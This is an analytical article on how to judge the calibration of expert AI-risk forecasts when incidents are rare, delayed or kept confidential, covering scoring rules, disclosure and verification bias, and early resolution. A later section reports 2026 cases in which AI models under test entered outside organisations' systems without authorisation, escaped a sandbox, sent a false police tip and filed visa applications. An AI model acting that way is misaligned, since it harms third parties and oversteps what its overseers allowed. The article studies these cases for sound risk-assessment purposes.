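# Calibration of expert judgement about AI risk when incident outcomes are scarce or confidential

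## What is calibration, and why does it need known outcomes?

Calibration is the match between the probabilities a person states and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 10% chance, about 10% of them happen. The idea has a long history in weather forecasting and the psychology of judgement. Calibration matters for artificial intelligence because companies and public bodies ask experts how likely AI systems are to cause serious harm. The experts' answers are hard to check because most of the relevant outcomes are rare, years away or confidential.

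Suppose a company is about to release an AI system. A safety assessor, someone who judges a system's risk for its developer, an outside evaluator or a public body, estimates a 1% chance that the release leads to a serious incident within a year. The year passes without a reported incident. That outcome fits the 1% estimate, but it fits an estimate of 0.1% just as well and an estimate of 20% not much worse, since events with a 20% chance fail to happen four times out of five. There may also have been an incident that the company kept to itself or that nobody noticed.

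There is also no true figure to compare the 1% with. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of the early research, treat a probability as a person's degree of belief. We can check only whether the event happened, and one event is too little to judge a forecast by. A 70% forecast may still have been sound even if the proposition turns out false. But if a forecaster assigns 70% to each of 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 prove true, something is wrong with the forecasts.

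Researchers usually test calibration by collecting many probabilities for statements whose truth they already know or soon will. They sort the answers into bands (60% to 69%, for example), work out what share of the statements in each band were true, and plot that share against the average probability stated. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the points lie on the diagonal. The plot cannot include forecasts whose outcomes nobody knows.

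### Calibration, discrimination and overconfidence

An assessor can be calibrated and still be of little use. If one release in fifty goes wrong, an assessor who says 2% every time is perfectly calibrated but does not help the company decide which release to hold back. That decision requires discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. An assessor can also discriminate without being calibrated, for example by giving 30% to every release that goes wrong and 20% to every other release.

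Overconfidence means probabilities too close to 0 or 1, or ranges too narrow. People easily confuse it with underestimating risk, perhaps because the overconfident expert they remember is the one who said that nothing would go wrong. But a 1% chance of an incident is a 99% chance of none, and an expert who gives a 99% chance of disaster is making an equally bold claim. The four possible errors look like this:

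| Stated chance of an incident | Share of cases with an incident | Estimate of the risk | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | too low | overconfident |
| 95% | 70% | too high | overconfident |
| 10% | 1% | too high | underconfident |
| 70% | 95% | too low | underconfident |

Lichtenstein and colleagues found overconfidence in most of the tasks they reviewed. It was especially strong when people estimated ranges. Ranges that should have missed the true value only 2% of the time missed it 20% to 50% of the time. Correcting for overconfidence would raise an expert's 1% estimate of an AI risk but lower a 95% estimate, so the finding doesn't justify raising every estimate.

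### Scoring a set of forecasts

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Someone who believes the chance is p and reports f expects a score of p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which equals p(1 − p) + (f − p)². Lower scores are better, and this one is lowest when f equals p. Scoring by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome lacks this property. An assessor who believes the risk is 1% would then do best by reporting zero, which is a poor incentive in a safety assessment.

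In 1973 Allan Murphy split the Brier score into parts. For yes-or-no events the split, as Lichtenstein and colleagues set it out, comes to this:

Brier score = base-rate term + calibration term − discrimination term

The base-rate term is b(1 − b), where b is the share of all the events that happened, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions. The other two terms require grouping the forecasts by stated probability. The calibration term is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. The discrimination term is the average squared gap between that share and b. Both averages are over all the forecasts.

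Suppose an assessor forecasts whether outside testers will get round the safeguards of each of 100 AI systems within a week. She gives the testers a 10% chance of success with 60 systems, and they succeed with 12 of them (20%). She gives them a 90% chance with the other 40, and they succeed with 28 (70%). Overall, they succeed with 40 of the 100 systems.

| Term | Working | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.240 |
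| Calibration | 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.2)² + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.7)² | 0.022 |
| Discrimination | 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.4)² + 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.4)² | 0.060 |
| Brier score | 0.240 + 0.022 − 0.060 | 0.202 |

A colleague who said 40% every time would have perfect calibration, no discrimination and a score of 0.240, which is worse than the assessor's. The assessor is overconfident at both ends. She states too little risk for the systems she thinks strong and too much for the ones she thinks weak. If she had forecast 20% and 70% for the same groups, she would have scored 0.180. The calibration term alone would not have shown her whether to raise or lower each forecast, because squaring removes the direction of an error. None of the overall measures that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed separates overconfidence from underconfidence, so she has to compare her forecasts with the outcomes in each group.

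### How many outcomes a test needs

Those 100 forecasts were informative because 40 of the events happened. Most assessors hope that serious incidents are much rarer than that. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a serious incident at 0.1% per deployment and another puts it at 1%. If the true rate is 0.1%, the chance of seeing no incidents in 100 independent deployments is 0.999^100, or about 0.90. If it is 1%, the chance is 0.99^100, or about 0.37.

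A clean record is therefore about two and a half times as likely under the lower estimate. Someone who began by thinking the two experts equally likely to be right would now favour the lower estimate by 71% to 29%, which is hardly enough to dismiss the expert with the higher estimate. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of a clean record falls below 5% only after about 300 deployments, and if it is 0.1%, only after about 3,000. A single incident in the 100 deployments would not settle the matter either, because that result is only about four times as likely at a rate of 1% as at 0.1%.

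Scoring rules do not solve this problem. If the true rate is 1%, a forecaster who gives exactly that rate will have an average Brier score of 0.0099, where lower is better. An expert who says 0.1% will do worse by (0.01 − 0.001)² on average, or about 0.00008, so a tenfold error about the risk adds less than 1% to the score. The same error adds about a quarter under the logarithmic rule, also a proper rule, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. But the penalty applies only when there is an incident. After every deployment without one, the expert who said 0.1% scores better than the forecaster who said 1%, under either rule and whatever the true rate.

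The arithmetic also assumes that the cases are independent. A hundred deployments of closely related systems behind the same safeguards may share a weakness, and would then provide far fewer than 100 independent tests.

### When experience teaches judgement

Weather forecasters are the usual evidence that people can learn to be well calibrated. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, wanted each prediction to carry a number showing how far to trust it. By 1976 forecasters in the United States had been stating probabilities daily for several years, and Lichtenstein and colleagues judged weather forecasters "quite well calibrated", in contrast to the people in most other experiments. Where forecasters gave ranges for quantities such as the next day's high temperature, Lichtenstein and colleagues thought the good results might have come from training, experience,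 special instructions or the kind of quantity involved.

Physicians did less well. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (2009), in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, studied physicians treating possible pneumonia patients at an outpatient clinic. The physicians overestimated the probability of pneumonia, although they were sensitive to differences in how well symptoms predicted it and appeared to use the base rate correctly. They had some of the knowledge that discrimination requires but were still miscalibrated. Daniel Morgan of the University of Maryland and colleagues later gave four clinical scenarios to 553 physicians, nurses and physician assistants in eight US states, who also overestimated the likelihood of disease, according to the limbic's *Doctors overestimate disease likelihood in common clinical scenarios*.

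A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, regardless of whether she said 70% or 10%, but a physician who sends a patient home may never learn what happened to him. Physicians may also consider missing a case of pneumonia worse than treating a patient who doesn't have it, so some of the physicians' overestimate may be caution rather than error.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth generalised from such cases to distinguish kind learning environments from wicked ones. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) defines a kind environment as one where feedback is accurate and plentiful and links outcomes to the right judgements. In a wicked environment, feedback is poor, misleading or missing. The paper's example is a physician in an early twentieth-century New York hospital who was known for recognising typhoid early. He felt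 patients' tongues and predicted typhoid, and the plentiful feedback seemed to confirm his skill because he was always right. He had no such skill, and his hands were carrying the disease from patient to patient.

Hogarth and colleagues look for mismatches between the cases a person learns from and the cases the person has to judge. One mismatch arises when the data are filtered. A personnel manager who hires only applicants with high test scores never sees how the others would have performed. Similarly, a safety assessor whose advice the company always follows would never learn which of the systems she blocked would have done no harm. Another mismatch arises when the judgement affects the outcome. If the manager's chosen applicants get excellent mentors, their later success makes the test look better than it is. For an AI assessor, the effect could easily run the other way. If the developer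 responds to her warning by adding safeguards and nothing happens, the warning looks mistaken.

Hogarth and colleagues point out that more data might not help in such cases, because the mismatch is systematic rather than random. They also think it is unclear how someone who knows that observations are missing should correct for them.

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating flaws in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein had spent much of his studying its successes among people such as fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for genuine skill. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have had enough opportunity to learn them through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. The second condition depends on the first, because experience can give accurate feedback only where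 the task is predictable, a point that Larrick and Feiler also stress in *Expertise in Decision Making*.

A fire commander judging whether a building will soon collapse meets both conditions. Kahneman and Klein think experts who make long-term political forecasts fail the first, because large historical developments are too complex for anyone to predict. Skill can also vary within one job: weather forecasters do better with routine temperature and rain than with hail. It is hard to say whether AI risk meets the first condition because it falls so far short of the second. There may be reliable early signs that a system will cause serious harm, but without known outcomes nobody can find out which ones they are.

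Kahneman and Klein believe that most professionals have fractionated expertise, meaning they are skilled at some of their tasks but not others. Financial or intelligence analysts get ample feedback on their short-term judgements and grow confident. That confidence carries over to their long-term judgements, even though feedback on those is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". An AI safety assessor fits this pattern fairly well if they learn within days whether testers got past a safeguard but never learn whether a release helped someone do serious harm.

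The assessor also cannot tell by introspection which of her judgements are skilled. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, statistics from the training school indicated that the assessments had negligible predictive value, but he still felt just as strongly that he understood each candidate. Good judgement may require feedback, but people can receive feedback without changing.

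### Three reasons why feedback fails

Feedback on judgements about AI risk can fail because the event is rare, because it is far off, or because its outcome is private. Outcomes for rare events come in on time, but nearly all of them are "no", so the assessor needs many more cases. With a distant event, such as a catastrophe at some time before 2100, there may be nothing to score for decades, however many people make the forecast. When an outcome is private, someone already knows whether the incident happened, but the person whose judgement it would test does not. Disclosure would solve this last problem at once, but not the other two.

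Confidential outcomes can also harm calibration more than rare ones. A forecaster of rare events can see how little evidence she has. But if a company keeps an incident confidential, she may record that none occurred and adjust her later estimates in the wrong direction.

How much this affects people depends on where they work. Forecasting panels bring together domain experts and superforecasters (generalists who have forecast accurately in tournaments) and may ask them about events years or decades ahead. That delay is a large part of their difficulty, and they usually can't see companies' internal records. A developer's safety team judges particular systems before release and can consult the company's own tests and incident logs, but it knows much less about competitors' incidents and may never have seen a serious one. Outside evaluators test a system for a limited time and may hear little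 afterwards about how it behaved in use. Regulators can in principle compare several developers, but they depend on what companies must report by law or choose to volunteer.

If the company in the opening example had a serious incident and kept it confidential, its safety team could score the 1% forecast against a "yes", while the panel, the evaluator and the regulator would keep scoring it against a "no".

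## How much of the AI incident record is hidden, and how does that distort judgement?

The public hears of an AI incident only if somebody notices it and somebody then discloses it. For any group of deployments, the relation is:

Rate of publicly known incidents = true rate × chance of detection × chance of disclosure once detected

The last two terms multiplied together give the disclosure rate, the share of all incidents that become public. Detection can fail because nobody reads the logs or the affected organisation doesn't realise what happened. Disclosure can fail because a company tells no one or tells only the victim. The same relation holds for a narrower audience such as a regulator, which has its own chance of hearing about each incident.

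### An accurate assessor who looks too pessimistic

Suppose a safety assessor gives each of 200 deployments a 5% chance of an incident. Ten incidents occur, which matches her forecasts. The developers detect six of the ten (60%) and disclose three of those six (50%), so the disclosure rate is 30%. An outsider who counts the public incidents finds three in 200, or 1.5%, and concludes that the assessor overestimated the risk more than threefold.

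Scoring her forecasts does not help if the scorer has only the public record. The table compares the Brier scores of her 5% forecast and a forecast of 1.5% for every deployment.

| Forecast | Score against the true outcomes | Score against the public record |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.0160 |
| 1.5% | 0.0487 | 0.0148 |

The 5% forecast scores better (lower) against the true outcomes but worse against the public record. Both forecasts also look about three times as accurate against the public record as they are, because seven of the ten incidents count as deployments where nothing went wrong.

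If the assessor treats the public record as feedback, she will cut her forecast to 1.5%. The next 200 deployments again produce about ten incidents, and the public again learns of about three, the number she predicted. She now looks perfectly calibrated but underestimates the risk more than threefold. More cases would only make her more confident in the wrong figure, as with the filtered data that Hogarth and colleagues describe.

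Discrimination also gets worse if developers differ in candour. Suppose two developers each have 100 deployments and five incidents, but one discloses three and the other discloses none. The two are equally risky, yet someone who learns from the public record will put the first developer's rate at 3% and the second's at zero. A change in candour over time has a similar effect. If the disclosure rate rises from 30% to 60% while the systems stay the same, the number of public incidents doubles.

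### When investigators check only the suspicious cases

Undisclosed incidents make a risk look smaller than it is, but investigators can make it look larger if they check only the cases that seem suspicious. Suppose a monitoring program flags 20 of 200 deployments. Six of those 20 had incidents, as did four of the other 180. Investigators who check only the 20 find an incident rate of 30%. An assessor who said 5% then looks six times too optimistic, although 5% is the correct rate for all 200 deployments.

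The monitoring program also looks better than it is, because it flagged every incident the investigators know about but only six of the ten that occurred. Statisticians call this verification bias. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes analysed it in 1983 for medical tests, where doctors are more likely to check the diagnosis of patients who test positive than of those who test negative.

The correction depends on checking some of the unflagged cases. If the investigators picked 45 of the 180 at random, or one in four, they would expect to find one incident. Multiplying by four gives an estimate of four incidents in the unflagged group, ten across all the deployments and an overall rate of 5%. This works only if the choice of cases is unrelated to whether they had incidents, so it would fail if the investigators had picked those 45 because customers had complained about them. The estimate is also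 imprecise when incidents are rare. A random 45 would miss all four incidents about 31% of the time, and the investigators would then put the overall rate at 3%.

Estimates of how common incidents are depend on which cases investigators include. In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests in which a model could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, belonging to three incidents, in which a model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems, or about four in every 100,000 runs. Someone who had read only those six transcripts would know that such access was possible but not how common it was.

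Even the figure of four in 100,000 applies only to the kind of run that Anthropic reviewed. The company had selected runs where trouble was possible, and the models lacked the safeguards used in public releases. Anthropic later searched a much wider range of tests. In a statement quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), it reported milder cases but nothing similarly severe so far. Investigators sensibly start where incidents are most likely, but they will tend to overestimate the rate elsewhere if they extrapolate from those first findings.

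### What the public record can still rule out

The disclosure rate is usually unknown. If three incidents are public from 200 deployments, the true number could be anywhere from three to 200, provided the reports are accurate. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about disclosure.

| Assumed disclosure rate | Implied number of incidents | Implied true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 1.5% |
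| 60% | 5 | 2.5% |
| 30% | 10 | 5% |
| 10% | 30 | 15% |
| 1.5% | 200 | 100% |

If experts agree that the disclosure rate lies between 10% and 60%, the true rate lies between 2.5% and 15%. Chance widens the range further. With ten incidents and a disclosure rate of 30%, between one and five incidents will become public about 92% of the time.

Forecasts that are too low are much easier to detect from the public record than forecasts that are too high. An assessor who gave each of the 200 deployments a 0.1% chance of an incident would have expected 0.2 incidents. Even with full disclosure, the chance of three or more would then have been about one in a thousand, and any hidden incidents would count further against her forecast. A 5% estimate implies ten incidents, so three public ones are evidence that it was too high only if there is reason to think that more than 30% of incidents become public.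 A critic who calls 5% alarmist is therefore making a claim about how much companies disclose as well as about the technology. Someone who defends an estimate of 15% on the same record would also have to justify its implication that nine in ten incidents stay hidden.

### Questions that public reports resolve

Forecasting tournaments often use published sources to resolve their questions. The answer to "Will this company's AI system cause a serious incident this year, according to credible news reports?" depends on both whether an incident happens and whether journalists find out. An assessor who believes that the risk is 5% and the disclosure rate 30% should answer 1.5%, which gives her the best expected score under a proper scoring rule. But a regulator would be wrong to read her 1.5% as an estimate of the risk itself.

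Two forecasters can also give the same answer while disagreeing widely about the risk. One may give 1.5% because he thinks the risk is 1.5% and companies disclose everything, while another may give 1.5% because she thinks the risk is 15% and companies disclose a tenth of it. No number of questions resolved from public reports would show which of them is right. Organisers could reveal the disagreement by asking separately for the probability of an incident and the probability that it would be disclosed, but with only public reports to go on, they could still score only the product of the two.

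A forecaster may also discriminate well on such questions by knowing which companies publish their failures, which is a different skill from judging which systems are dangerous.

Delays in disclosure can change the right answer to a forecasting question even if every incident eventually becomes public. Suppose each incident becomes public three months after it happens, and a question counts only incidents that happen and become public within the calendar year. Incidents from October to December would not count. If the chance of an incident during the year is 5%, and incidents are equally likely throughout the year, the right answer is about 3.75%.

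### Forecasts that resolve early

A deadline can also make forecasters appear to have underestimated risk. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) examines forecasts of events that can happen at any time, such as earthquakes. The question "Will it happen by 2035?" can resolve as "yes" on any day before the deadline, but as "no" only when the deadline arrives.

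Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 events a 10% chance of happening within ten years, spread evenly over the period. After a year, about one of the events has happened. The other 99 forecasts are still unresolved and drop out of the analysis, which leaves a single 10% forecast for an event that happened. The forecaster appears to have badly underestimated the risk, despite having made no error.

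Lehmann first demonstrated the effect in a simulation. He generated 100,000 random events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each one. Whenever he sampled the results before all the deadlines had passed, the events appeared to happen more often than the forecaster had predicted. The points on the calibration plot returned to the diagonal only after every deadline had passed.

He then tested real forecasts from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. The data covered 435,259 forecasts by 12,795 people on 2,018 events whose outcomes were known by August 2024. Only 35 of the events (1.7%) had deadlines after that date. One of these was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including the 35 events raised the rate at which events happened, for given forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points, enough to shift the calibration curve visibly.

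So few events could have this effect because all 35 were "yes" answers. If any had not happened, its question would still have been open and therefore missing from Lehmann's data. A shift of 1.47 points would matter little for forecasts around 50%, but it would more than double the apparent frequency of events given a 1% chance. Many questions about serious AI incidents are in that range.

Analysts can remove this bias simply by leaving out every question whose deadline is later than the date of data collection, even where they already know the answer. Metaculus adjusts for the bias in its published track record. Some forecasts then can't be scored for a long time. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published probabilities of Californian earthquakes over the following 30 years, and Lehmann sees no clean way to score them before 2038. He would prefer forecasters to give a probability for each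 year, so that analysts could check the years that have already passed. An expert's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 has the same defect, which yearly probabilities would also remove.

Leaving out the early answers corrects the analysis but not the forecasts, which may themselves be biased. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, consider forecasters who receive their score as soon as the event happens and who value an early reward more than a late one. Such forecasters have a reason to exaggerate the chance of the event. Let p be the probability that a forecaster believes, q the part of it that falls in the first of two periods, and r the extra weight the forecaster places on a score received early. Under the Brier score, the most rewarding report is:

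(p + qr) / (1 + qr)

Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening within two years, with half of that chance in the first year, and values an early score 20% more than a late one. If the question can resolve early only as "yes", the forecaster does best by reporting 10.9%. The exaggeration is modest here and disappears if the forecaster values early and late scores equally. If the question could resolve early only as "no", the forecaster would do best by understating the chance. Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence in tournament data that forecasters respond to this incentive, and concluded that forecasts on the first kind of question probably overstate the chance that events happen soon.

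Hidden outcomes and early resolution can distort the scores of forecasts about AI incidents at the same time. Hidden incidents make forecasters look too pessimistic, while early "yes" resolutions make them look too optimistic. The two errors partly offset each other, though they may differ in size, so an analyst who removes the early "yes" answers but ignores the undisclosed incidents may make the scores less accurate.

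### From news reports to company filings

Measuring the disclosure rate directly would require a complete list of incidents, including the secret ones. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, instead measured how many incidents already known to the public could be identified in listed companies' filings to the US securities regulator.

The researchers started with the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from media reports. It held 1,389 incidents dated from 2019 to 2026, of which they could match 307 to 21 companies listed in the United States. For each matched incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports over the following 12 months.

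| Closest match in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A related legal consequence only | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

An investor could therefore identify seven of the 307 incidents, or 2.3%. Those seven tended to involve large sums or legal proceedings. The property company Zillow, for example, reported charges of about $304 million for winding down a business that bought and sold homes by algorithm. To check their search, Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 of the other 300 incidents and found no missed disclosures.

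Securities filings cover what is material to investors, many AI incidents cost the company little, and no general US rule required companies to report AI incidents during the period, so the low figure is not evidence of concealment. All 307 incidents were already public, so 2.3% is the share of publicly reported incidents that also appeared in filings. It cannot serve as the disclosure rate in the relation at the start of this section, because the study's design cannot show how many incidents never reached the news.

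Our World in Data, which charts the database in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, warns that the true number of incidents is probably higher than the database shows because it relies on public media reports. Chincholikar and Chawla note that the database does not systematically cover failures that companies resolved internally. They also had to leave out 243 incidents at private companies, a category that included OpenAI and Anthropic.

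Researchers could also have searched in the other direction, collecting incidents from the filings without consulting the database. The overlap between the two lists would have helped them estimate how many incidents both had missed. That estimate requires the lists to be independent, though, and the costliest incidents are probably more likely to appear in both.

If serious incidents are more likely to become public than minor ones, the public record misleads assessors less about the outcomes that matter most. The filings contained two of the 42 incidents that Chincholikar and Chawla classed as severe and four of the 215 they classed as limited. With so few disclosures, their test had only about a 56% chance of detecting even a fivefold difference, so it is still unclear whether serious incidents are more likely to become public.

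*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), an analysis of more than 30,000 company filings, found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, though the mentions were often generic. Chincholikar and Chawla found no corresponding rise in the disclosure of actual incidents. In the 278 cases where a filing contained general language, that language matched both the technology and the harm of the incident only 84 times. The growing number of warnings is therefore weak evidence of whether incidents are becoming more common.

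### How long the 2026 incidents stayed hidden

In 2026, several AI developers disclosed incidents in enough detail to separate the delay in detecting them from the delay in disclosing them. Hoefer (2026) makes a similar distinction in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, which describes at least three clocks that an incident starts.

The series began with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. On 21 July it disclosed that its models had left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, covers the attack, which took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July.

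The disclosure led both companies to search their older records. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had identified its three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. It notified its testing partner and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

OpenAI's search found that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June, and the company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The best-documented case involves a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a model entered the portal on 19 June and OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The company emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.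 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident on 24 September, as reported in News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026).

Anthropic disclosed a further group of incidents on 9 October, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. In one, a model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip on 18 July about an unsolved murder. PJ Media, citing the police, reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

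Another Anthropic model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. It submitted one in May 2026 and the other 19 in August of either 2025, according to PJ Media, or 2026, according to HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*. The table shows the resulting lags, with ranges where only the month is known.

| Incident | Event | Discovery by the developer | Public disclosure | Event to discovery | Discovery to disclosure |
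|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: access to three organisations' systems | From April | 24 July | 30 July | 85 to 114 days for the earliest | 6 days |
| Anthropic: first visa application | May | Late September | 9 October | 4 to 5 months | About 2 weeks |
| OpenAI: Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September | At most 54 days | At least 43 days |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | 21 July | 9 days | 1 day |
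| Anthropic: false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October | 72 days | 11 days |
| Anthropic: 19 visa applications | August 2025 or 2026 | Late September 2026 | 9 October 2026 | Up to 2 months, or over a year | About 2 weeks |

Google belongs on the list too, although only its overall delay is available. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that one of Google's Gemini models broke into three companies' systems during an outside laboratory's test. Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and only did so when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

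In Anthropic's cases, most of the delay came before the company knew anything had happened. Detection took 72 of the 83 days that the false police tip stayed hidden, and more than nine-tenths of the delay in the earliest of the three break-ins. A rule requiring companies to report promptly after discovery would have shortened only the rest of the delay. In the Medicare case, by contrast, at least 43 of the 97 days of delay came after OpenAI had recorded the incident. Fischer and Presta note that OpenAI later admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

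Victims did not reliably notice the incidents. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and in Philadelphia a spam filter caught the false tip before any investigator saw it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports another case, in which Anthropic learned from an outside tip in April 2026 that a few contractors had been using models outside their assigned work. That access had been open for several weeks.

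Hugging Face did notice its incident, and that case has by far the shortest lag in the table. More damaging incidents may well become known sooner because the victim is more likely to notice them, but one case is weak evidence for that. Most of the others were mild. Anthropic said the incidents it disclosed in October had "minimal real-world impact", so their lags may be a poor guide to how long a catastrophic failure would stay hidden.

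The table also leaves out every incident that is still secret. As with early resolution on Metaculus, the quickest cases enter the data first, so an average of these lags would be too short. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that an expert cited by Reuters suspects leading AI companies have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed. His suspicion is plausible but doesn't include a number. A company's absence from the table doesn't show that it had no incidents, because it may not have looked for them.

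The disclosures are concentrated between July and October, but the incidents go back at least to April. An assessor who counted them by publication date might conclude that the models had suddenly become more dangerous that summer. Much of the apparent surge came from companies searching records they had not examined before, although the models may also have become more capable of causing trouble. The same delay will make the most recent months look safer than they were until the companies have searched those records too.

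### What an outside forecaster could have known on 1 July 2026

Suppose that on 1 July 2026 someone had asked an outside forecaster whether any OpenAI or Anthropic model under test had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems since the start of the year. The correct answer was yes. At least one of Anthropic's three incidents had happened in April, and a letter to the company from the office of US Representative Casar dated another to June. OpenAI's model had entered the Medicare portal 12 days before the forecaster was asked.

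None of this was public. The closest thing to a warning was an Anthropic document from April about the testing of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reported that the model had escaped a restricted environment during a test in which it was told to try. A careful forecaster could have taken this as evidence that models were able to do such things, but she could not have known from it that they had already done so to outside organisations.

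Better access to the companies' incident logs would not have helped her much, because by the companies' own dates, neither had yet discovered any of these incidents. Even their safety teams would have scored a forecast of "no incident" as correct. The evidence was in test transcripts that nobody had reviewed for such incidents. There may have been earlier signs. The Office of Representative Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone had observed unusual network traffic before 23 July, and complained that the company had not addressed the question when first asked.

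The forecaster's score would have depended on when someone calculated it. If she had put the chance at 20%, her Brier score against the public record on 1 July would have been 0.04, which is good. After Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July, it would have been 0.64. If the question had been about OpenAI alone, her score would have stayed at 0.04 until 24 September.

Knowing that some incidents were hidden would not have been enough to correct her estimate. Dividing three public incidents by a disclosure rate of 30% gives a total of about ten, but if she had counted no public incidents of this kind by 1 July, the same calculation would have given zero at any disclosure rate.

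## How well calibrated were experts in other fields with rare or secret outcomes?

Intelligence analysts, nuclear engineers and spaceflight managers have estimated the chances of rare or secret events for decades. Researchers have scored some of those estimates. A few groups did very well, and others did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. The groups also erred in different directions.

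### Canadian intelligence forecasts

From March 2005 to December 2011, 15 analysts in the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit attached numbers to their forecasts about the Middle East and Africa. For example, if an analyst wrote that a country was very unlikely to start a war in the next six months, the internal version of the report gave the chance as 1 in 10, but the finished version left the number out. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 of these forecasts.

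Two specialists from outside the analysts' division established what had happened. As a check, both coded the same 50 forecasts, and they agreed on 90% of them. Although the forecasts were secret, many outcomes were public, since a war or an election result is hard to hide. That made the forecasts much easier to score than estimates of incidents that a company can keep confidential.

About 94% of the forecasts fell on the right side of 50%, and the average Brier score was 0.074. It breaks down like this:

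0.240 (base rate) + 0.016 (calibration) − 0.182 (discrimination) = 0.074

The calibration term corresponds to a typical gap of about 13 percentage points between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Most of that gap came from underconfidence, with forecasts on average 7.6 percentage points too close to 50%. The analysts were more underconfident on questions that were harder or mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suspect the analysts were cautious by professional habit, because they had to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical officials. The analysts weren't simply evasive, though, as they gave very few forecasts between 40% and 60%.

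The events were also far from rare. A base-rate term of 0.240 means that either about 40% or about 60% of them happened. The analysts could clearly tell likely events from unlikely ones, but the study did not test whether they could tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk, because their scale had nothing between 0% and 10%.

Mandel and Barnes also tried to correct the forecasts by moving them away from 50%, for example from 75% to 90% and from 25% to 10%. This cut the typical gap from about 13 percentage points to under 5. They chose the correction using the same forecasts they tested it on, so it might work less well on new ones. It also turned every 10% into 0% and every 90% into 100%. This does little harm to an average over 1,514 ordinary forecasts, but a safety assessor who made the same correction would treat a serious incident with a 10% chance as impossible.

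### The judgements nobody could score

The scored forecasts were only 39% of the judgements in the Canadian reports.

| Type of judgement | Number |
|---|---|
| Explanation of a past or current event | About 980 |
| Conditional forecast ("if X happens, Y is likely") | About 580 |
| Forecast without a number | 372 |
| Forecast with a number but an ambiguous outcome | 381 |
| Forecast excluded for other reasons | 48 |
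| Scored forecast | 1,514 |
| Total | About 3,880 |

The forecasts without a number used words such as "could" or "might". Most of the forecasts with ambiguous outcomes were worded too loosely for the specialists to say whether the event had happened. Mandel and Barnes checked whether leaving out both groups had made the analysts' scores look too good. The average Brier score was still good, but it rose to 0.090 when they gave the ambiguous cases partial outcomes, such as 0.75 for an event that had more or less happened, and to 0.097 when they treated the forecasts without a number as 50%.

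Neither check covered the conditional forecasts. Nobody can score "if X happens, Y is likely" unless X happens, so a safety assessor's warning about removing a safeguard remains untested as long as the company keeps the safeguard.

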